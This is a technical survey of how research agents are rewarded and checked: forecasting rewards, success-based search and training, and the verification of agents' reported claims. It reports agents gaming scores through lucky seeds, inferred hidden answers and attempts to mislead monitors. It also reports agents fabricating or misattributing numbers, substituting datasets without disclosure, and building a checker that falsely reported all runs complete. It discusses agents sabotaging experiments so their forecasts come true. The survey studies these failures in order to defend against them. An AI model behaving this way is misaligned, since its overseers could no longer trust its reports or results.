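A research agent usually needs to know how much a particular change will help in its own setting, and published rankings rarely show this. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, including training language models from scratch and making them run faster. Each record gives the starting system, the change and the measured gain or loss. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours per record.

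Claude Opus 5 received records from one setting and predicted the effects of changes it hadn't seen. The score was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and averages 0 for random orders. Across five settings, the records raised the score from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from other settings also raised the score, from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining setups. In one setting, the model scored 0.89 with records and the lowest reasoning effort, but at most 0.65 without records, however much it reasoned.

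The effect of a change depends on the system it is applied to. A simpler predictor, which looked up similar past changes, predicted that a variant of Muon, a training method, would bring a gain of 0.018 because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

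Wang and colleagues showed that past experiments contain useful information, but they didn't train the model's weights, so they didn't test whether rewarding forecasts would teach a model to extract it. When the model chose 3 experiments in each of eight rounds, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher if it had records from the same setting. Predicting 16 candidates cost about $6, roughly 5% of the cost of running one typical experiment.

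In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 machine-learning programs and the results of running them. Most of the programs had crashed or run out of time. The model learned to predict the error messages, training logs and scores that a new program would produce.

The trained model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs from 17 tasks that also appeared in the training data. The best model that was only prompted, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 41.1%. On three new tasks, the trained model scored 53.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 42.1%, so much of the lead depended on familiarity with the tasks. A rule that used only the past results for each task predicted 55.2% of the validation scores to within 5%, compared with 78.1% for the trained model.

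The model predicted outcomes better when they could be known from reading the code. It predicted every syntax error but was weakest on programs that exceeded the time limit, because running time depends on the size of the data and the model. Its predictions were also more accurate when it was more confident, so Ko and colleagues skipped runs whose results it was sure of. This saved 30–40% of the execution time and broadly maintained the quality of the solutions. They always ran a program that the model expected to set a new best score, so the final result always came from an actual run.

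In a split reward, the agent predicts an experiment's result and is rewarded for how well the prediction matches the actual result. Predictions can also be used in training without this split. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes rewarding research agents according to the results that another model predicts for their solutions, which makes training three to four times faster. The agent then earns more for solutions that the predictor rates highly, so it can gain by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a partial safeguard in which a few of the top-rated proposals are run and their real results are given to the predictor.

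### Predicting laboratory results

Forecasts are much less accurate when the experiment involves chemicals or living cells. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions were easier than those that required a number.

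The experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy was about 5% on results they thought impossible to predict without running the experiment and about 80% on those they thought very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results. The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as predictable, so some questions were easier for them, but their own ratings didn't identify which ones.

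A Brier reward would target overconfidence before it improved the predictions. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time but always claims 90% confidence. Its average Brier penalty is 0.65. If it learned to claim 20% confidence, the penalty would fall to 0.16, even if it got no more answers right. That change would be worthwhile because scientists can plan around accurately stated uncertainty, but a trainer could easily mistake the rising reward for growing scientific insight.

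Sehwag and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and let them search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. The agents had to rank experiments by result, such as chemical reactions by yield. On 100 public tasks, the best average rank correlation was 0.478, but the researchers had chosen most of these tasks partly for their difficulty. They also used 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, chosen without reference to any model's score. On those, 12 of 13 agent configurations did significantly better than random.

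GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it took 4.8 times as long. The agents' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), because the agents shared simple assumptions about which factors raise or lower a result. Agreement among models may therefore only reflect a shared mistake, so trainers can't replace the experiment with a vote among several models.

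### Lower cost without more skill

An agent that picks its own forecasting questions can lower its expected penalty without gaining skill by choosing events that are nearly certain. If it forecasts the true chance, its expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for an event with a 0.99 chance, compared with 0.21 for a chance of 0.7. The agent could also design an experiment too small to detect anything. If the test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, a forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of less than 0.05.

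The remedy is for someone other than the agent to set the questions. If the agent answers the same question in every rollout of a group, comparing rollouts within the group removes the benefit of an easy question. The trainers still need questions with uncertain answers. In the comparison of psychology papers described earlier, 96% of the standard papers supported their first hypothesis, so an agent asked about such papers could do well by always predicting success. Tu and colleagues left out rankings that simply rise or fall with one factor, such as concentration, and results whose differences were too small to distinguish from measurement error.

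If the agent must choose its own questions, because that is part of research, trainers can pay only for improvement over a reference forecast $b$ that the agent can't influence:

$$R = (b-y)^2 - (p-y)^2$$

An honest agent that knows the true chance $q$ earns $(b-q)^2$ on average, where $b$ is the reference forecast. If the reference forecast is 98% and the true chance is 99%, the agent earns 0.0001. If they are 50% and 70%, it earns 0.04. A frozen copy of the model from before training could supply the reference forecast. The agent would then look for questions that the frozen copy gets wrong. Some of these questions would be valuable, but others would only be obscure.

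An agent that also runs the experiment can make its forecast come true. In the calibration study, it could predict that the new method will fail and then choose a poor learning rate for that method. The agent would receive no penalty for its forecast, and its code could still pass every unit test. Although the reward formally favors neither outcome, it could push agents towards false negative results because it's usually easier to make a method fail than to make it succeed.

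Rewarding success can remove the motive for sabotage in some settings. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in its own answers. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the model has a chance $s$ of being right and says so, it earns $s - s(1-s) = s^2$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so trying is always at least as good. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, this depends on the Brier penalty having an upper limit. With the logarithmic penalty, which has none, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and would do better to fail on purpose.

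A split reward lacks this protection because it deliberately gives nothing when the method succeeds. It is safer to separate the forecaster from the experimenter. The trainers freeze the design and the code before asking for a forecast, and the verifier runs the experiment with new random seeds. If the agent wrote the code, it could have weakened the new method before the freeze, so another agent or a person would have to write it, or at least check that both methods got a fair trial. The new seeds also limit how accurate any forecast can be. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that, across 24 experiments run nine times each, the unavoidable error in predicting a score was at least 0.211 times the typical change between successive scores, so trainers shouldn't expect an honest agent's error to be lower.

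A model can appear to predict results it has already seen. It may have read them during earlier training, found them on the web or seen them in an earlier pass through the same questions. Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data, and turned off web search. Tu and colleagues allowed searching but kept the results in a separate grading system, removed identifying details from the tasks, monitored the agents' tools and required an agent to stop if it came across the results. Runs in which an agent encountered details that identified the source study did not do measurably better. The 16 tasks built from unpublished experiments offer the best protection, because no agent could have found the results.

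The general remedy is to score forecasts only on results that appeared after the model's training cutoff, and to retire each question once the model has trained on its answer. This makes good questions scarce. The 405 SciPredict tasks cost $336,000 to prepare, or about $830 each. News questions cost less and resolve within weeks, but an agent learns little about designing experiments from them.

### Accurate forecasts with poor explanations

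The most direct evidence on whether better forecasting brings better explanations comes from two of the versions that Mule and colleagues trained with DAPO. One gave coherent reasons and scored 71.4%, while the other gave none and scored 72.7%. The version that kept calling methods "more recent" also scored 71.4%. A reward for the choice alone could not distinguish between them. Even the coherent reasons may not have caused the choices, because the researchers judged how the explanations read but did not test whether changing them would change the answer.

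A model can also forecast well from patterns it can't explain. New methods usually beat old ones on benchmarks, so an agent could earn substantial reward by predicting that they will, without knowing why any method works. Such shortcuts are less reliable in laboratory science. Tu and colleagues read selected runs and found that some agents ran elaborate simulations of quantities that had little influence on the measured result. Others started with an accurate ranking, then made it worse by relying on an unchecked assumption. A Brier reward would penalize these errors on average but wouldn't show which step was wrong.

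None of these experiments rewarded a research agent for its forecasts and then examined the conclusions it wrote. Turtel and colleagues trained on news, and Mule and colleagues trained on choices between two published methods. MLE-World learned by imitation, while Wang and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues tested models without changing their weights. A direct test would train two copies of an agent, one with forecast rewards and one without, and give both the same finished experiments. Experts would then judge their explanations without knowing which copy wrote them.

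## Rewarding whether the idea works, for comparison

A split reward leaves out whether an idea works, which removes a reason for the agent to fabricate success but also discards information about which ideas work. Suppose an agent proposes a hundred new training methods and three of them work. If the trainers reward only the coding, reproduction and forecasting, those three proposals get no more reward than the other 97. Training then does nothing to encourage more like them, and the agent may never learn to find ideas that work.

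The argument is strongest where nobody can tell whether an idea is good by reading it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier studies in which expert reviewers often found language models' research ideas convincing, but the ideas proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. Rewarding an agent for forecasting whether ideas will succeed could help it recognize good ones, but coming up with them is harder.

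In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that experience has to change the model itself. They compare a model whose weights never change to a student who can't internalize the new ideas behind an assignment. Better prompts may help the model improve a solution, but they don't change the model. As examples, they cite Go and protein folding, hard problems on which systems that learned overtook systems that only searched.

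### A machine for testing ideas

To reward successful ideas, trainers need to test hundreds of them. Si and colleagues built an automated executor that takes an idea written in ordinary language and returns a score. A coding model writes ten versions of the changes the idea requires to an existing program, and it can revise each version that doesn't fit the program up to two times. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs, and a worker then runs the experiment and records the result.

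Si and colleagues used the executor on two problems in AI research. The post-training task was to find a better method than GRPO for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a fixed time, scored by accuracy on a validation set. The pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch to a given level of prediction error as quickly as possible. Instead of timing each pre-training run to that level, they gave every run 25 minutes and scored it as 1 divided by its final error, and they timed only the best solution.

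During development, several proposed changes let the small language model see the words it had to predict. Si and colleagues then fixed the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word fragment at a time. For the post-training task, they put the validation code where the executor couldn't edit it.

The first method was evolutionary search. In each round, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas and the executor scored them. Some of the next round's ideas were variations on those that had beaten the baseline. For the rest, the model was given a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The scores changed the prompts but not the model's weights.

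| Task | Baseline | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course that set the post-training task as an assignment and from a public leaderboard for the pre-training task. Search found both solutions within ten rounds. On the pre-training task, search also clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas from GPT-5 without feedback, so the scores helped.

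The winning ideas were modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% by removing two parts of GRPO and carefully tuning the settings of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 won the pre-training task by changing the network, tuning settings and averaging successive versions of the model. The 69.4% is the best of many scores on one validation set, so it probably includes some luck, but luck is very unlikely to account for all 21 points of improvement. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the ideas work on other datasets or larger models.

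### Why training raised the average but not the best

Si and colleagues then used the same scores to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. Each group had 256 ideas on the post-training task and 128 on the pre-training task. An idea that failed to run scored 0. They trained only the model that proposed the ideas, not the one that wrote the code.

The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 on pre-training. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The best score matters more for research because one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas.

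Even the higher averages are below the baselines, which score 0.480 and about 0.307. Much of the gain could have come from fewer failures. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, the averages would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71% on post-training and from 63% to 80% on pre-training.

An invented example shows how a reward for success can work against ambitious ideas. A safe idea runs 90% of the time and then scores 0.50. An ambitious idea runs only 40% of the time. When it does run, it scores 0.45 nine times out of ten and 0.70 the tenth time. The average rewards are

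$$0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.36 \times 0.45 + 0.04 \times 0.70 = 0.19$$

GRPO therefore favours the safe idea. Yet in 256 attempts at each, the ambitious idea would score 0.70 about ten times, while the safe one would never score above 0.50.

The trained model settled on safe ideas. Before training, 51 of its 128 proposals about pre-training were one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalization step for another or averaging successive versions of the model. By the end of training, 119 of 128 were.

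Its reasoning also became much shorter. Si and colleagues found that in the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning consistently failed to run more often than the 30% with the shortest. The executor received only the finished idea, so the length of the reasoning couldn't have caused the failures directly. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement. Ideas that failed to run received zero reward, so training discouraged long reasoning.

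A score of zero often reflected the coding model more than the idea. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas, 84% ran when Sonnet implemented them and 42% ran when GPT-5 did. Rewarding success in this way therefore partly rewards ideas that are easy for the coding model to implement.

Si and colleagues tried three fixes, but saw no clear gain and stopped them early. Adding earlier results to the prompt made little difference. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long but didn't raise scores. Penalizing ideas that resembled the previous round's kept the proposals varied, but scores rose no faster than in the main run.

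The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 while the training used the much smaller Qwen3-30B. A stronger model might have started with more good ideas for the reward to reinforce.

### Rewarding the best result instead of the average

The fault may lie in averaging rather than in rewarding success. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the usual goal of maximizing expected reward for the narrowing of outcomes, and proposes a correction that keeps several good outcomes in play. Yuksekgonul and colleagues change the goal in a different way. For a reward $R$, they maximize

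$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the highest rewards dominate. In the invented example, the average of $e^{\beta R}$ at $\beta = 10$ is 134 for the safe idea and 77 for the ambitious one. At $\beta = 20$, it is about 20,000 for the safe idea and 51,000 for the ambitious one, so training now favours ambition. No single value suited every task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust $\beta$ as training proceeds. They also let the model build on its earlier solutions, chosen by the best result each has led to.

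They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, using 50 steps of 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500 per problem. The model set records on several problems. Its program for a standard GPU calculation took 2,198 microseconds on one chip, versus 4,531 for the best human entry. On a mathematical problem posed by Erdős, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. These results are the strongest evidence here that updating a model's weights based on success can lead to better solutions.

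More recent work suggests that this kind of training still explores too little. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for curiosity. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. A token earns the bonus when it isn't the model's most likely choice and the change is harder to predict than usual. Adding the bonus improved average results over three runs on five of six mathematical problems and on a biology task. On the sixth problem, the average matched the best known result. The programs were also more varied, though Feng and colleagues caution that varied code doesn't prove varied ideas.

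For all these problems, a computer can score any proposed solution, and the only aim is a higher score. A mathematical construction either achieves a bound or it doesn't. Experiments are noisier, and rewarding the highest score also rewards lucky runs and the exploitation of flaws in the scoring.

### Agents that search against a score

Anthropic has used success scores to direct whole teams of research agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

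$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the weak teacher is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student at 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The agents proposed methods, trained small models to test them, and shared their findings and code. Their own weights didn't change. On a dataset of people's preferences between chat responses, they reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods rather than just tune old ones, and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked.

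The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They tried many random seeds and built on the one that happened to score best. They worked out some of the hidden answers from how their score changed between submissions. On mathematics and coding datasets, they found patterns that revealed the labels without the weak teacher. Patching the environment led to new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

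Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on datasets that the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted it poorly, but this is the only test at that scale.

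*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each for up to 48 hours. To test each method, the agents trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program measured the improvement on three to five benchmarks. This training changed the small model's weights but not the agents' own.

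The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of possible improvement a method achieved. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 10% gets 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average. If it makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, it gets 0. This makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

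The best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the conversational audits, which were not used in the selection.

Chen and colleagues made gaming harder. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results, and could not change it later. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that it matched the paper. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead a monitor. Only one of the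 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% excludes undetected cheating, so the results on unseen tests are more reassuring than the low rate.

The winning methods may have harmed some abilities that the score didn't count. They lowered measured instruction-following for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. They passed the capability check because it rejected only drops too large to attribute to chance, which with 200 test prompts meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

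The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted any. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner came from roughly 150 scored methods. The result mostly shows the benefit of repeated testing, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

Agents can settle on a few ideas even when nobody trains them. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, and assigning each a different direction made progress faster and final results better. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, yet the variety of ideas had no clear relation to the scores. So training on success probably amplified a tendency Qwen3-30B already had, and how much that tendency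 hurts depends on whether the popular approach is good.

### When the choice depends on the test results

A score also shapes research when a system uses it to decide which of its own experiments to pursue or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, make this choice in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement, but both systems let the model that chose between experiments see the test results.

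Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from the systems. From each project, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the order of the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This reversal would not change a selection based only on training and validation results. Each system chose 200 times with the original results and 200 times with the reversed ones.

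| System | Experiment chosen | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The test results clearly influenced both systems, but The AI Scientist much more strongly. The experiment doesn't measure how much this would inflate a published result. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy near 80%, choosing the best of five equally good methods would add only about half a percentage point. Repeatedly revising a method against the same test set could add more. The systems ran on older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

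The errors were more obvious in another experiment, in which Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100%. It had used a smaller sample of the data or made up a new dataset, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change. Luo and colleagues attribute these substitutions to internal feedback that favours quick routes to a high score.

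A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice such choices. A language model looking for selective reporting was right 53.5% of the time, close to chance, when it saw only the paper, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### Search without training on success

The success scores in these studies did different jobs, and only some of them changed the weights of the model doing the research.

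| Work | What the success score changed | Did the researching model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, search | The ideas shown in the next prompt | No |
| Si and colleagues, training | Qwen3-30B, which proposed the ideas | Yes |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, separately for each problem | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3 models, separately for each problem | Yes |
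| Wen and colleagues | The methods that agents tried next | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The methods that agents tried next | No |
| Luo and colleagues | The experiment that a system selected | No |

Claude's results on the two safety projects, and the 69.4% and 19.7 minutes from evolutionary search, all came from models whose weights stayed fixed. These results show that a researcher does better when it can see which ideas worked. A split reward limits only what the agent is rewarded for during training, so an agent trained on just code, reproduction and forecasts could still run an experiment, look at the score and use it to choose its next idea.

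These results also don't show that training can omit rewards for success. Claude and GPT-5 were trained extensively before these projects began, and some of that training may have rewarded solutions that worked. None of the search experiments compares models with and without that training.

The experiments that did change the weights also don't show whether rewarding success produces a better researcher. Si and colleagues trained on one task at a time, and the model's ideas became safer but no better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got better solutions, but they wanted one excellent answer to a single problem and deliberately ignored whether the model would do any better on the next. Rewarding success can therefore improve the search for a particular answer when the score is trustworthy.

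Agents could still game a measure of success even if it were removed from their training reward. Wen and colleagues' agents picked lucky seeds and extracted hidden answers because their task was to raise a score, even though their weights weren't updated during the project. An agent trained with a split reward could do the same if asked for the best result.

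## Keeping unrewarded claims true to the evidence

A split reward gives an agent no incentive either to exaggerate its conclusion or to get it right. Trainers therefore need another way to keep the claim in line with the evidence. The papers that agents already write contain examples of the errors this method would have to catch.

### What goes wrong in agents' papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, what research should follow from their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups and listed the conditions each would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each, they started from the original paper, its code and its data, and submitted a new paper with their own code and logs. GPT-6 Astra, also one of the nine agents, graded the 135 submissions.

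Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check, whose rules the agents knew in advance. One rule is that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. Eleven of the 21 came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had none. No submission met all of the scientists' conditions.

The pass mark was strict, because each submission had to meet all of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 18 only 40% of the time. But this strictness doesn't explain most of the failures. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the criteria would raise the number of passes only to 31, all from the same three agents.

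In 90 of the 114 failing submissions, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Only two submissions contained outright faked results, which the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

Many of the errors came from careless checking. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was done, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical kernel at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. Claude then built a completion checker from the launch program's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

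Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked individual numbers in the same submissions. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, and 211 were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors. Of these, 158 were supported by the right source in the agent's files, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong place in the agent's files.

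One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the unconstrained baseline's score. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching value on record was the number of seconds a step had taken. Agents also reported a standard deviation as a mean, and one seed's result as an average over several seeds. Even the six missing numbers may not have been made up, since an agent can calculate a value while writing and never save it.

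These mistakes do harm even if they are innocent. If the baseline's score appears under the new method's name, the comparison is wrong. A paper can also reach a false conclusion when all its numbers are right, as in the cases described earlier, where the results were correct but the mechanisms were wrong.

Nobody outside the companies that built these agents knows what rewards they used in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes that developers typically release research agents without a runnable specification of the reward. The audits therefore show how claims fail, but they don't show that a split reward caused the failures. The companies may have rewarded checkable work, impressive answers, or both.

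*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that unprompted gaming was more common on open-ended research tasks (30.5% of runs) than on narrowly specified ones (2.9%).

### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

Automatically searching the agent's files for each number in the paper misses most unsupported numbers, because misattributed numbers are in the files too. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

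Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the matching value in the files. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words in the label and file path, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose a sentence has nine relevant words and a label has four. If they share three, there are ten different words in all, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, there are 12 different words and the score is about 0.10. The checker certifies a number only if the score is at least 0.12.

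It also repeats the calculation for ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real value has to beat all ten, because some files contain so many similar numbers that almost any value could be matched to a plausible label. This step cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 labelled results that the checker certified, or 92%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the checker's thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the answers. The checker achieves this accuracy by certifying only about 23% of results. In the submissions reserved for the final test, people could trace an estimated 57% of the uncertified results to the right source. A trainer who treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore punish agents mainly for accurate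 numbers.

A language model covers more than the checker but is easier to fool. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, against the checker's 49%, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, against the checker's 7. Of the results that nobody had used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were sound. It makes sense to let the checker certify what it can and have the language model sort the rest for people to read.

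The integrity verdicts depend on which model is the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-6 Astra, 12 passed instead of 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's, and Anthropic's above the open-weight ones, so GPT-6 Astra's high marks for its own developer's agents probably don't come from favouritism alone. But the exact figure of 21 passes is less informative than the pattern of failures.

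If a judge checks only a few numbers, agents can also neglect the rest. The official judge applied between two and three criteria on traceable numbers to each submission, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually met them. But the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the others, though they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to confirm this. A reward based on the judge would give every agent a reason to be less careful with numbers that aren't headline results.

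### Fixing the study before it runs

Checking a finished paper against its files can't show whether the agent ran the study it was supposed to run. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a study contract, which a person approves before the agent starts. It fixes:

- the question and the broadest claim that the study may support
- the data
- the methods to compare
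- the measurements and the rule for deciding the result
- every run that the agent is expected to make
- the evidence that each claim requires
- who approved the plan
- which changes the agent may make along the way

The agent can draft the contract and propose amendments, but only a person can approve them, through a channel the agent doesn't control. A digital fingerprint of the approved version reveals any later edit. Software then compares the contract with records of what the agent ran. This check works only if the agent can't rewrite those records, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge.

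The idea resembles a Registered Report, with a program doing part of the editor's job. It suits a split reward because a claim must meet the same conditions whichever way the result comes out. In the calibration study from the opening section, "the method helps" and "the method does not help" would need the same datasets, the same runs and the same decision rule. The contract can therefore stop the agent from publishing a claim, but it doesn't give the agent a higher reward for either answer.

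The list of expected runs prevents a common distortion. Suppose the contract calls for 24 runs, 12 with the new method and 12 with the baseline. Four of the new method's runs go badly and the agent drops them as failures. The remaining eight have an average calibration error of 0.05, against 0.06 for the baseline, so the new method seems better. If the four missing runs had an error of 0.12, the true average would be

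$$\frac{8 \times 0.05 + 4 \times 0.12}{12} \approx 0.073$$

and the new method would be worse. A reader who sees only the 20 reported runs has no reason to suspect this. Under the contract, the agent must account for all 24, and repeating a failed run counts as another attempt at the same run, not as a new one. The contract also has to state in advance how to treat runs that crash and give no result at all, because they can't simply enter the average.

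The permitted scope limits how broad a claim can be. A study that tested a medical classifier at one hospital might support a claim about that hospital's data but not one about hospitals in general. If the contract requires an outside test for the broader claim and the agent has none, the software blocks that claim and allows the narrower one.

Waks and Glocker show that reading a study's output can't replace a contract. Two studies could submit identical files, with no record of which patient each medical scan came from. The first study's contract requires that record because the study is meant to show that a classifier works on new patients. The second study's contract doesn't, because the hospital will use the classifier only on patients it already knows. The same output is therefore invalid under the first contract and valid under the second. A judge that sees only the files must treat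 both cases alike, so it can't do better than chance if the two cases are equally common. A more capable judge wouldn't help, because the files don't show which contract applies.

They also ran a small test with eight pairs of study packages, each with one sound version and one with a planted fault. Eighteen language models reviewed each package separately and could answer that it had a defect, that it was clean, or that they couldn't tell.

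| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The executed plan differs from the approved one | 18 |
| The compared methods got unequal training budgets | 17 |
| The claim extends beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to rebuild the study are missing | 17 |
| The work changed after approval | 16 |
| A result file doesn't match its fingerprint | 16 |
| Nothing states how the data were split | 2 |
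| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The models nearly always noticed a contradiction inside the package, including an overstated claim. They rarely flagged a missing data split or results file, which they could have known to expect only from a contract. They never called a faulty package clean. When they didn't flag the fault, they abstained or failed to return a usable answer. Their instructions were to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, so abstaining was often right. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 views of sound packages.

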